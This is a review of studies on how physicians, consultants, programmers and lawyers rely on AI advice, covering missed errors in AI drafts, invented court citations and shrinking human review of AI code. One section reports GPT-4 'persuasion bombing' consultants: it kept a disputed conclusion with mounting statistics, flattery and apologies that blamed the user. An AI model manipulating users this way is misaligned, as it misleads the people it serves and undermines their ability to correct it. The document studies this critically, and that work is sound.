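*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomized study of physicians who teach internal medicine. They rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as advice from a human specialist, and adopted its recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they thought it came from AI or a human specialist.

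Ben Shitrit and colleagues (2026) also found little sign that knowing the source mattered. Physicians first put 25 clinical dilemmas to three AI systems and rated the answers. Later, the same physicians rated answers without knowing whether they came from an LLM or a human. Across 100 answers, median scores were similar in the two stages (p = .90).

This is weaker evidence than the randomized study. The blinded stage always came second and included human answers, so the stages differed in more than whether the physicians knew the source. A high p-value also doesn't prove that two sets of ratings are equal. The researchers measured satisfaction but not clinical accuracy, so the physicians may have been equally satisfied with good and bad answers.

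These results are a reason not to count on physicians' suspicion of AI as a safeguard. A physician who follows an AI as readily as she follows a specialist has to find any error in the advice itself. Treating the two alike is still sensible if their advice is equally good.

### Errors in messages to patients

The physicians in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes for each case. Answering patients' messages is more routine, and some physicians now start from an AI draft. In a simulation, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before sending.

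Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors in the four flawed drafts. One had a typo in a medication's name, and another gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), only one of 20 physicians corrected all four errors in AI-drafted patient messages. Between 13 and 15 failed to deal adequately with each error, and 35 to 45 per cent sent the faulty drafts unedited. Yet 15 agreed afterwards that the drafts were safe to use. Since 19 of the 20 had sent at least one error, at least 14 of those 15 must have done so.

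The drafts may have persuaded these physicians, or the physicians may not have read them carefully. The missed typo suggests careless reading. A confident tone won't convince a physician that a drug has a different name from the one she knows, so a physician who left the typo in probably overlooked it. Physicians also missed all four errors about equally often. If they had read every draft closely, one would expect them to catch the typo more often than the other errors, since spotting it takes much less medical judgment than, for example, recognizing ketoacidosis. With only 20 physicians, though, the study could have missed a moderate difference between the errors.

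Careless reading probably doesn't fully explain the missed errors. Between 13 and 15 physicians missed each error, but only 7 to 9 sent the draft unedited. The other 4 to 8 edited the draft without fixing the error, so they must have read at least part of it.

The reply about the stomach bug was also harder to fault than a false statement, because general advice about stomach viruses can be correct in itself. To see the danger, a physician has to reread the parent's message and consider what else could explain the child's symptoms. Only five of the 20 flagged the omission. Biro and colleagues suggest that a plausible answer from the AI may stop physicians from looking for alternatives. They also point to heavy workloads, and note that physicians may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound.

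Tone could have contributed to this. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* reports that 75 per cent of the physicians considered the drafts empathetic, and a sympathetic reply may look finished. But Biro and colleagues did not compare sympathetic drafts with neutral ones. They also had no group of physicians who wrote replies without a draft, so it isn't clear how many would have missed the blood clot or the ketoacidosis anyway.

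A better test would give some physicians the original drafts, some the same drafts without the sympathetic wording, and some only the patients' messages. If physicians missed as many errors in the neutral drafts as in the originals, tone would not be the problem. If those who wrote replies from the messages alone recognized the ketoacidosis much more often, the drafts must have kept the others from using what they knew.

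*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses to patient messages* reports that some physicians using AI drafts in practice complained of an "overly nice tone" but kept the pleasantries while changing the substance. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* finds that physicians use few of the drafts and nearly always need to edit them.

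### Consultants who questioned an AI

Unlike a physician reviewing a finished draft, someone working with a chatbot can ask it to justify its answers. Randazzo and colleagues studied what happened when management consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) did this with GPT-4. Walsh, in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, reports that 72 consultants analysed a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommended one for investment. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, puts the sample at 244, so the 72 may be those who tried to check the AI's answers.

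The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the appeals in GPT-4's replies using Aristotle's categories of ethos, pathos and logos. The last column of the table compares each category with warm, sincere or confident wording.

| Appeal | Examples from GPT-4's replies | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility (ethos) | Apologizing for errors but calling them minor; displaying calculations; blaming the user for missing data | Sincerity cues and confident framing |
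| Logic (logos) | Citing precise figures and comparisons that supported the original answer | Mostly content |
| Emotion (pathos) | Echoing the consultant's language; agreeing with them; writing "we" | Persona warmth |

When consultants questioned GPT-4's answer, it first gave more statistics to support it. When they pushed further, it added apologies, flattery and assurances about its effort and transparency, but kept the same conclusion. If they still objected, it combined a wider range of appeals. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

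Some of the apologies contained no admission of error. In one, GPT-4 wrote, "I apologize for the confusion — it seems you did not provide any financial data". This sounds considerate, but it blames the consultant for the missing data. Someone who took the apology as a sign of honesty might doubt her own work instead of the AI's.

The study is unusual in showing sincerity cues in professional work, but it can't show how much they mattered, because the researchers did not have GPT-4 apologize to some consultants and make the same claims neutrally to others. A consultant who eventually accepted its answer might have liked the flattery, believed the figures or run out of patience. Randazzo acknowledges the last possibility, saying that a person may be "just simply beaten down enough" to accept the output.

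A good adviser would also make some of the appeals. A consultant who asks GPT-4 to justify a recommendation should expect reasons and figures, and defending an answer is a fault only if the answer is wrong. Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and technology, doubts that the task had a correct answer. He adds that a business student might also defend an approach against an expert's criticism. Researchers have scored BCG consultants on a business case with a single correct answer, so such tasks can have one. Downes also complains that the study tested GPT-4 as it was in 2023. That is harder to answer, because newer models may react differently to criticism.

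Hila Lifshitz, another of the researchers, goes well beyond the evidence in concluding that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised". A log of persuasive replies shows that questioning a chatbot can be a poor way to check its work, but professionals have other ways. For example, a consultant can recalculate a growth rate from the company's accounts, where the chatbot's flattery can't affect the result.

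The researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat and asking the AI for neutral, academic replies. Which helps more depends on why consultants give in to the AI. Neutral replies should help if flattery and apologies persuade them. But if unreliable figures persuade them, the same figures in a neutral tone could do just as much harm, and may even look more trustworthy.

GPT-4's persistence seems to conflict with the second-opinion experiment, where the AI often repeated the physician's diagnoses. An AI may tend to stay close to the first answer in a conversation, whether a person or the AI gave it, which could explain both results. If so, a professional could get an independent check by starting a new conversation and leaving out both her own answer and the AI's earlier one.

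### Programmers and insecure code

Programmers can become overconfident about an AI's work even when the AI has almost no persona. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), 47 participants did security-related tasks, such as encrypting text or adding a name and age to a database. All of them could search the web, and 33 could also use an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. The other 14 worked without the assistant.

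Participants with the assistant wrote insecure solutions more often than those without it on four of the five tasks analysed. They were also more likely to believe their code was secure. Two raters judged the security of each solution, with kappas between 0.68 and 0.88, so inconsistent marking is unlikely to explain the difference in security.

The assistant's output was mainly code, which participants could copy into their own solutions, so warmth or apparent sincerity probably doesn't explain their confidence. They were more likely confident because the code seemed to work, which can reassure a programmer much as a fluent explanation can. If a program encrypts a message and then decrypts it correctly, the programmer has some evidence that it works, but the encryption may still be easy to break.

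Participants who gave the assistant clear instructions and asked it to write small helper functions got more secure code. Feeding its earlier output back to it could repeat or magnify a security problem. The consultants had a similar difficulty, since they too kept working in a conversation that already contained the mistake.

The experiment provides little evidence about professional programmers. Two-thirds of the participants were undergraduates, and only 15 per cent, about seven people, wrote code for a living. The researchers adjusted for programming experience and previous exposure to security, but seven professionals split between two groups are too few to show whether professional experience protects anyone. Perry and colleagues warn mainly about a false sense of security among inexperienced users.

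Another early experiment, by Sandoval and colleagues, found a smaller effect. According to *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024), participants who wrote C code with an AI assistant produced 10 per cent more security bugs than those without one. Perry and colleagues call that result inconclusive, and their own C task also had mixed results, so the harm may depend on the programming language.

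Both experiments are now mainly of historical interest because coding tools have changed so much. By 2023, a replication study had already found that 27 per cent of an assistant's code suggestions were insecure, down from 37 per cent in the original study. As tools improve, accepting their code without a close look becomes less risky on average, but programmers may also find it harder to stay alert to the remaining errors. Biro and colleagues suspect this happened to the physicians who received mostly sound drafts.

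In a survey by Snyk, a software security company, 56.4 per cent of software professionals said insecure AI suggestions were common. But a programmer who knows this still needs security knowledge to spot which line of code is unsafe, and Perry and colleagues did not require their participants to have studied security. A capable programmer may not know how to choose a safe encryption method, so these tasks were partly outside some participants' expertise.

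## Experiments on experts working outside their own field

A programmer who knows nothing about encryption still has habits that might help her review code, such as testing a claim before she accepts it. If such habits protect experts from bad AI advice, they should also help with unfamiliar subjects, whereas protection that depends on knowing the subject should not carry over. In the Dr Fox study, professionals heard a lecture outside their field, but there was no lay audience for comparison. Medical students and physicians have judged the same skin photographs, but that task was within medicine for both groups.

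### Physicians treating an invented disease

The experiments in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* used a fictitious disease and drug so that clinical knowledge would not help. In the first experiment, 105 people who said they were physicians, with an average of 13 years' experience, saw 60 fictitious patients one at a time. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered.

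The labels were wrong. The drug raised the recovery rate from 20 to 70 per cent in both groups. In the second experiment, with 118 other physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70 per cent of patients recovered with or without it.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | True value for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Working drug: rated effect (0 to 100) | 69.5 | 51 | 50 |
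| Useless drug: patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: rated effect (0 to 100) | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

With the working drug, the average physician left about ten more patients untreated in the group labelled less sensitive than in the other group. At the drug's true success rate, that would mean about five fewer recoveries among 30 patients.

The physicians' ratings also point to a mistake that has little to do with the AI. The ratings hardly changed between the two experiments, although the drug's true effect fell from 50 points to zero. For patients labelled highly sensitive, both average ratings were close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered in each experiment. Many physicians may have judged the drug by how often patients got better after taking it, without subtracting the rate of recovery among untreated patients. Every controlled trial relies on comparing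 treated with untreated patients, and the comparison requires no knowledge of the disease. Even if physicians have this critical habit, most did not apply it in these experiments.

The physicians had a better excuse for believing the labels than for believing in the useless drug. In the first experiment, a typical physician treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. The difference between recovery rates in samples that small has a standard error of about 14 points, so her own patients could not rule out a modest difference in sensitivity. In the second experiment, a typical physician had roughly 35 treated and 25 untreated patients to compare. The standard error was about 12 points, so a rating of 67.6 is more than five standard errors from zero.

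The researchers also argue that deferring to the AI at first was reasonable for someone who knew nothing about the disease. Physicians learn to follow established classification systems unless they have a strong reason not to, and the physicians weren't told whether this AI had passed any tests. This defence applies less to the final question, which asked how well the drug had worked, because by then each physician had seen 60 outcomes.

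Physicians who considered the AI more reliable were not detectably more influenced by its labels. The experiments had no group that saw the patients without labels, or with labels from a human colleague, so they don't show how much the AI's authority mattered. Tone can't have mattered, because the AI supplied only a label.

### Lay volunteers on nearly the same task

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2025), in *The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources*, had already given a similar task to 99 internet users and 170 psychology students. They did not attribute the labels to an AI, and they gave some participants an ample budget for the drug and others a tight one. Internet users with an ample budget gathered balanced evidence, treating both kinds of patient about equally often, but still rated the working drug as more effective for those with the favourable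 label.

The table uses the published test statistics to roughly compare physicians with lay people. It shows how far the label shifted each group's behaviour and ratings, in standard deviations of the difference between the two kinds of patient.

| Effect of the label | Physicians | Lay people, ample budget | Lay people, tight budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: treatment | 0.91 | 0.29 | 1.87 |
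| Working drug: rated effect | 0.70 | 0.71 | 1.45 |
| Useless drug: treatment | 0.95 | 0.77 | 1.33 |
| Useless drug: rated effect | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.92 |

The physicians' study did not vary the budget, so lay people with an ample budget are probably the fairer comparison. Ratings of the working drug shifted by the same amount in both groups, and the other three effects were larger among physicians. This doesn't prove that physicians are more suggestible, because attributing their labels to an AI may have given the labels more authority, and the students saw slightly different labels ("sensitive" and "non-sensitive"). But there is no sign in the figures that medical training led physicians to discount the labels when their clinical knowledge couldn't help them.

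### Physicians reading X-rays without a radiologist's training

Experts more often work at the edge of their field than entirely outside it. Emergency physicians, for example, regularly look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them than radiologists do. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared 138 radiologists with 127 physicians in internal and emergency medicine. Each participant saw eight chest X-rays with written findings and a suggested diagnosis, which was right for six and wrong for two. Human experts prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some participants it came from an AI and others it came from an experienced radiologist.

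Radiologists were better than the other physicians at recognizing poor advice. On a seven-point scale, radiologists rated wrong advice about 1.0 points lower than right advice, while the other physicians rated it only 0.4 points lower.

In the diagnoses, by contrast, wrong advice lowered accuracy by about as much in both groups (40 points for radiologists and 38 for the others), but this drop mostly measures how readily people agree. Gaube and colleagues counted a diagnosis as correct if the physician agreed with right advice or disagreed with wrong advice. Someone who accepted 70 per cent of all advice at random would therefore score 70 per cent when it was right and 30 per cent when it was wrong, which is also a 40-point drop.

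Sensitivity and specificity are more informative. The first three rows of the table are worked back from the published figures.

| | Radiologists | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice rejected (sensitivity) | 50% | 38% |
| Right advice accepted (specificity) | 90% | 75% |
| Rejections that were justified | 64% | 34% |
| Physicians who accepted both wrong suggestions | 28% | 42% |
| Physicians who rejected both wrong suggestions | 28% | 17% |

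Radiologists rejected more of the wrong advice and accepted more of the right advice than the other physicians did, so their training made them more discerning and not just stricter. When the other physicians rejected advice, the advice was correct about two times in three. Radiologists still accepted half of the wrong advice in their own field.

Radiologists also rated advice roughly half a point lower when they thought it came from an AI, but the supposed source made no significant difference to either group's diagnoses. From the ratings alone, researchers might have concluded that an AI is less likely than a colleague to mislead radiologists.

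Their low opinion of AI advice may not have lasted, either. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up that used only correct advice, found that radiologists rated AI and human advice almost identically. They were also more confident in their diagnoses when they believed the advice came from an AI. Marking the relevant part of the X-ray significantly improved the other physicians' accuracy but not the radiologists', which suggests that people with less training gain more from being shown where to look. Because none of the advice was wrong, the experiment can't show whether such markings would also have made the other physicians easier to mislead.

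### Feeling like an expert

Experts working outside their field might be safe if they noticed they had left it and looked things up. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015), Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning tested how well people notice the limits of their knowledge. They asked people how familiar they were with various terms, including some the researchers had invented. Claiming to know an invented term is called overclaiming.

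*Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an experiment in which 100 people rated their knowledge of personal finance and of 15 financial terms, including three invented ones, such as "annualized credit". People who thought they knew more about finance claimed more knowledge of the invented terms, regardless of how much they actually knew. In a similar test, warning people that some terms were fake did not remove the pattern.

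Those results are correlations, but another experiment raised people's sense of expertise directly. The researchers randomly assigned participants to take an easy geography quiz, a hard one or none. Those who took the easy quiz felt more knowledgeable about geography and were more likely to say they knew of places that don't exist, such as Cashmere, Oregon.

An easy quiz makes people feel knowledgeable without teaching them much. Real expertise, by contrast, gave people modest protection against claiming false knowledge in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?* (Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, 2024). Across 17 studies, people who knew more about a topic were less likely to claim knowledge of invented terms in it. Comparisons of experts with novices in medicine and developmental psychology found the same pattern. The protection was strongest among people who also felt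 like experts.

A specialist therefore risks feeling like an expert on subjects she doesn't know. This may happen more in neighbouring subjects than in distant ones, since the 2015 experiments found that feeling expert in one domain was linked to overclaiming in that domain. A cardiologist may think of kidney disease as part of medicine, which she knows well, and feel she recognizes a test that a chatbot has made up. She is unlikely to feel like an expert on contract law. None of these experiments involved AI advice, so they show only why she might fail to check the chatbot's claim, not that she would act on it.

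### Rejecting too much

An expert's confidence can also lead her to ignore good advice. In 2016, 70 US national security professionals and 301 online workers estimated a man's weight from a photograph. They also estimated the probability that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack, that Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by a certain date, and that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars that year. The two political questions were closer to the professionals' work than the others.

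After a first estimate, each person saw advice that came either from an algorithm or from other people, and could revise the estimate. The researchers measured how far people moved:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it completely. For the photograph, the advice was 163 pounds and the man weighed 164. Someone who first guessed 180 pounds and gave the advice a weight of 0.2 would reach a final estimate of 176.6 pounds. A weight of 0.5 would bring her estimate to 171.5, which is closer to the man's actual weight.

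Across the four questions, the professionals gave advice about 0.6 standard deviations less weight than the online workers did. The online workers trusted the algorithm more than they trusted other people, but the professionals discounted both heavily. With the algorithm's advice, the online workers forecast the three events more accurately than the professionals did.

The result suggests that professionals keep some critical habits outside their field, but these may be a general reluctance to take advice. Because the result combines questions from inside and outside their field, it doesn't show whether they were equally reluctant on both.

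It is also uncertain whether their reluctance made their forecasts worse. The advice put the chance of the cyberattack sanctions at only 12 per cent, and they happened. The researchers scored forecasts by squared error, from 0 for perfect to 2 for completely wrong. The advice averaged 0.68 over the three events, whereas answering 50 per cent every time would have scored 0.50. In hindsight, ignoring the advice on sanctions was not a mistake, and three events are too few to show how well the professionals' approach would work in general.

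Professional training does not always lead people to reject too much advice. In another experiment, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, identified targets with advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. They calibrated their trust in the algorithm better than a similar sample of the public did. Identifying targets is much closer to a cadet's training than estimating car sales is to a security analyst's.

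### Reviewers who knew the exact question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 to spend on the model. An author from each paper, who had spent months trying to answer the same question, then reviewed what the agent had written.

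Each reviewer rejected the agent's paper they were given, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One paper was about a method for detecting when new data differ from a model's training data. The agent had tried a few signals inside the model, found none worked and argued that no such signal was available. The paper's reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this conclusion a "huge leap". He also judged that the work largely repeated earlier research, which is hard to see without knowing that research.

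The reviewers did see merit in some of the agents' work. They were impressed by the literature reviews, thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas, and found a few minor results interesting.

AI tools had also reviewed the agents' papers and identified many of the same weaknesses as the human experts, including hand-picked examples. But the AI reviews listed the most damaging problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. One of the outside AI review tools even recommended accepting early drafts. The human experts seem to have added the knowledge of which flaws made the conclusions worthless.

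This study is a good example of experts using knowledge of their own field, but it is weak evidence about the effect of tone. The papers' writing had little appeal, since the reviewers found it hard to follow and one described it as "dense and heavily hedged". The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approaches. There were only two papers and both were poor, so the study can't show whether these experts would have recognized a good one. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, so someone who knew nothing about the subject could have found a reason to reject them.

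Kirgis and colleagues did not ask researchers from other fields to review the same papers, which would have shown how much specialist knowledge mattered. They argue that ordinary conference review suffers because many reviewers lack expertise in the papers assigned to them. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Poorly matched reviewers may explain some of the disagreement, but experts in a paper's subject also disagree about which papers to accept.

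### When one specialist rates mixed material

Suppose a hospital asks a cardiologist to rate a chatbot's answers about heart disease, kidney disease and insurance contracts. Even if she rates the heart answers accurately, the hospital shouldn't assume she will rate the others accurately. The X-ray experiment suggests that outside her field, her rejections may become unreliable first. If the chatbot's developer treats every answer she rejects as an error, it may replace sound answers about kidneys with worse ones.

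The hospital could check by including some answers that other specialists know to be right or wrong, and calculating her sensitivity and specificity separately for each subject. It should also let her pass on a question, although the overclaiming experiments suggest that she won't always know when to. This may be a bigger problem with kidney disease than with contracts, because she is more likely to feel qualified to judge medical answers.

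None of these experiments tested whether warm wording sways experts more outside their own field. The invented-disease experiment used bare labels, and the X-ray experiment varied the source of the advice but not its tone. The experiments support the idea that experts become worse at telling right advice from wrong when they lack knowledge of the subject. The claim that they also become as responsive to warmth as lay readers rests on theory, including the earlier odds example.

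*Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (2019) recruited 580 people with graduate training in one of six sciences or in philosophy. It tested whether expertise reduces the appeal of a different feature of wording, the needless mention of a more basic science, such as chemistry in an explanation of biology. But in *Three Preregistered Tests of the Reductive Allure Effect* (2025), the irrelevant chemistry did not make explanations more appealing in the first place, even with some of the original materials.

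A study of warmth could run into the same problem. Before testing whether cardiologists respond differently to warm replies about cardiology and about contract law, researchers would need replies whose warmth reliably sways lay readers. The warm chatbot in Yazan and colleagues' experiment is a reasonable place to start, but the evidence that it sways lay people is still weak.

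## Observation of daily work: court filings, code review, inboxes and fatigue

People in an experiment usually know that their task is to judge the AI's answer. A lawyer with a brief due, a programmer with a queue of code to approve and a physician with a full inbox have other demands on their attention, so records of their work better show how much professionals check in practice. But the records rarely show why an error got through. The professional may have believed the AI's text, skimmed it or never read it, and its tone could have misled her only if she read it.

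### Invented citations in court

LLMs sometimes invent court rulings, complete with names and page references. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions about filings that contained such material. It had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). In the United States, lawyers accounted for about 39 per cent of entries in October (587 of 1,492), according to Vaquill, a vendor.

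The number of new cases is falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He had 117 for the fourth quarter by late November, a pace of about 200 for the full quarter, although some recent rulings may not have reached him yet. He attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and tools. If he is right, it doesn't show that lawyers have become more careful.

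It is tempting to conclude from the totals that lawyers resist invented citations better than lay people do. But the database doesn't track all uses of AI in court filings, as Charlotin himself notes. With few exceptions, it includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. The count for either group is therefore the product of three unknown numbers:

cases = filings written with AI × share with invented material × share of those that a court identifies

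There are 800 cases involving lawyers and about 1,500 involving other people. If courts are equally likely to identify the problem in both groups, how the error rates compare depends on how many filings each group made with AI. If lawyers made twice as many, their error rate would be about a quarter of the other group's. If they made a third as many, it would be 1.6 times the other group's.

Courts may also be more likely to identify the problem in some filings than in others. An opponent might check a stranger's citations more carefully than a well-known firm's, and a judge might rule on a lawyer's mistake but overlook the same mistake by a lay person. Mislabelled cases are a smaller concern. Stanford CIS examined 117 US entries listed as involving lawyers or other legal staff in 2025 and found that only two involved people representing themselves.

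Even the true error rates wouldn't isolate the effect of expertise. Lawyers often have paid research services and colleagues who can check their work, whereas many people represent themselves because they can't get a lawyer.

### What the lawyers in one case believed

One early case is unusually well documented because the judge questioned the lawyers under oath. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over an injury, and Avianca replied that he had missed the deadline to sue. According to Judge Castel's opinion in *Mata v. Avianca*, Mata's lawyer Steven Schwartz asked ChatGPT to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline. Schwartz then asked for supporting cases, and ChatGPT produced fake ones.

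Schwartz had practised for about 30 years, but only in state courts. His side's memorandum described him as "completely unfamiliar" with the federal bankruptcy issue, and his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases. He was therefore working partly outside his field and without his usual means of checking.

Peter LoDuca signed the filing after checking it for flow and grammar. He hadn't read any of the cases it cited, because he trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years. ChatGPT's tone can't explain why he didn't check the cases, since he relied on Schwartz and there is no evidence that he asked how Schwartz had done the research.

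A careful reader would have doubted the main invented ruling, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. It begins as a claim over one man's death, then describes a different man being denied boarding on an overbooked flight. Castel calls its legal analysis "gibberish". Schwartz said the invented cases seemed reliable because they had captions, judges' names and detailed analysis that "sounded authentic". A lawyer is more likely than a lay person to recognize these as features of a real ruling, so Schwartz's training may have made the format more convincing to him.

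ChatGPT also sounded confident when Schwartz asked whether *Varghese* was real, replying that the case "does indeed exist" and was available in two major legal databases. In May 2023 he implied that such assurances had misled him. In June he said he had asked only after the court received the cases, when he already had doubts, and that the reply confirmed his suspicion that ChatGPT was unreliable. If the June account is true, the assurance can't have caused the filing.

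Castel found that these shifting explanations undermined Schwartz's credibility. Schwartz had also searched for *Varghese* and failed to find it, but did not say so when the court demanded copies of the cases. He had an obvious reason to exaggerate how convincing ChatGPT was, since an honest mistake would look better than knowing misconduct, so even his sworn testimony leaves it unclear how much the AI's confidence influenced him.

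In another case, a lawyer at one firm used AI tools to write an outline and sent it to lawyers at a second firm, who put the material into their brief (Central District of California, 2025). Apparently nobody at either firm checked the research, including the citations. Each firm may have assumed that the other had done so, but the order doesn't establish this.

The brief did impress one expert, Wilner, the special master handling the dispute for the court. He wrote that he was "persuaded (or at least intrigued)" by the authorities it cited, the ABA Journal reports, but when he looked them up to learn more, he found that they didn't exist. His habit of reading the sources protected him, since his legal knowledge hadn't made him suspicious of the brief.

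Checking whether a case exists takes little legal knowledge, since anyone can enter the citation in a free online tool. Other errors test expertise better. Hicks describes research in which even the strongest AI models sometimes conceded points that the client didn't need to give up, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings or relied on rulings that courts had since set aside. A lawyer has to know the client's case to notice a harmful concession. Those mistakes are less likely than an invented case to lead to a public ruling, so they could remain as common even while the count of invented citations falls.

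### Code review under load

Programmers' work leaves a more complete record, including the changes that caused no trouble. At many companies, a programmer submits each code change as a pull request, which a colleague reads and approves before it joins the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company whose technology chief had told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI.

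They did so within ten months. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as written by AI. The number of developers also rose, so total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle.

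The share that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a reviewer's comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The table combines these shares with the growth in volume, but it is a rough reconstruction because the published shares and volumes may not start from the same month.

| For every 100 pull requests at the start | Start | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 310 |
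| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers were commenting on more changes than before, but the number of changes that nobody reviewed had grown about ninefold. The tone of an AI's explanation can't have influenced a human reviewer on those unreviewed changes. It could have influenced reviewers who approved changes without comment, but they may have read every line, accepted the summary or just clicked the button.

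AI code reviewers took over much of the work, covering about 19 per cent of pull requests at the start of the period and 84 per cent by the end. Late in the period, the company also began to let some changes through after automated review alone. Much of the decline in human review may therefore have resulted from company policy rather than from individual programmers growing too trusting.

Comparisons of individual pull requests support this. He and colleagues compared AI-written changes with other changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the company set its target, the AI-written changes were no less likely to receive human review, drew about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer to get from first review to approval. That doesn't look like deference to AI, though the AI-written changes may have been more complicated in ways the adjustment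 missed.

The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise as review weakened. In the week or two after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, but they don't rule out security holes, service failures or hard-to-maintain code, which may take longer to appear. The count of undone changes also misses bad changes that nobody noticed, and fewer people were looking for them.

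The results come from one company that was unusually enthusiastic about AI. They show how much attention programmers had to spare, but not whether experience helped them use it well. He and colleagues found similar gains in output for junior through senior engineers, but did not compare how many errors each group caught as reviewers or measure the tone of AI-written explanations. To test whether confident explanations reduce scrutiny, a company could randomly show reviewers the same change with a plain or a confident description, and record how long they spent on it and which faults they found.

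*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organizations. About 80 per cent of pull requests without detectable AI use had a formal human review. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with detectable AI use, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. This suggests that the gap came from prolific contributors whose work gets little review, rather than from reviewers trusting AI-written code in general.

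The review rate for contributors the paper calls "fleet operators" fell below 30 per cent. It was already only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before the researchers could detect any AI use, so part of their lower rate predates the AI tools.

### AI drafts in the clinical inbox

Physicians don't use most of the AI drafts that hospitals put in their inboxes. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* includes three pilots that measured use during patient care.

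| Setting | Staff | Drafts used |
|---|---|---|
| Primary and specialty care | 93 physicians and other senior clinicians, 12 nurses, 14 medical assistants | 12% |
| Primary care, dermatology, oncology and psychiatry | 27 physicians | 17.5% |
| The same pilot at follow-up | 27 physicians and 17 nurses | 35.8% |
| Primary care and gastroenterology | 162 clinicians, mostly physicians | 20% |

In the second pilot, staff used 2.6 per cent of drafts with little or no editing. If that is a share of all drafts, and staff used 17.5 per cent of them, about one in seven of the drafts they used went out almost unchanged. In the simulation by Biro and colleagues, by contrast, 35 to 45 per cent of physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. Physicians in a simulation have no real patient to worry about, and they can't ignore the AI as easily when the task is built around its drafts.

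Low use of drafts doesn't prove that physicians detect errors. They may skip a draft because it is too long, they already know what to write or they never looked at it. In one pilot, physicians with access to drafts spent more time reading, spent no less time replying and wrote longer replies. They evidently weren't just pressing "send", but they could have spent the extra reading time on the draft or the patient's message.

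The increase from 17.5 to 35.8 per cent came when nurses joined the second pilot, so nurses may have been readier than physicians to use the drafts. In the first pilot, nurses were also more likely than clinicians or medical assistants to recommend the tool. Medical assistants generally have less clinical training than nurses, so enthusiasm did not simply fall as expertise rose. The groups also answer different kinds of message, and a nurse who mostly explains appointments and refills may get better drafts than a physician who interprets symptoms.

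In the second pilot, changing the AI's instructions reduced the number of "thumbs down" ratings but did not increase use. Here too, opinions of the AI and reliance on it did not change together.

Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) describes a Dartmouth-led analysis that used more than 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care physicians to estimate how much physicians would have to edit AI drafts. One patient, a 32-year-old woman who took medication for acid reflux, had persistent nausea. The AI draft suggested changes to her diet, while her physician asked whether she might be pregnant.

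A physician could improve the advice about food without noticing the missing question, as with the stomach-bug draft in the simulation. The analysis didn't include observations of physicians editing, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

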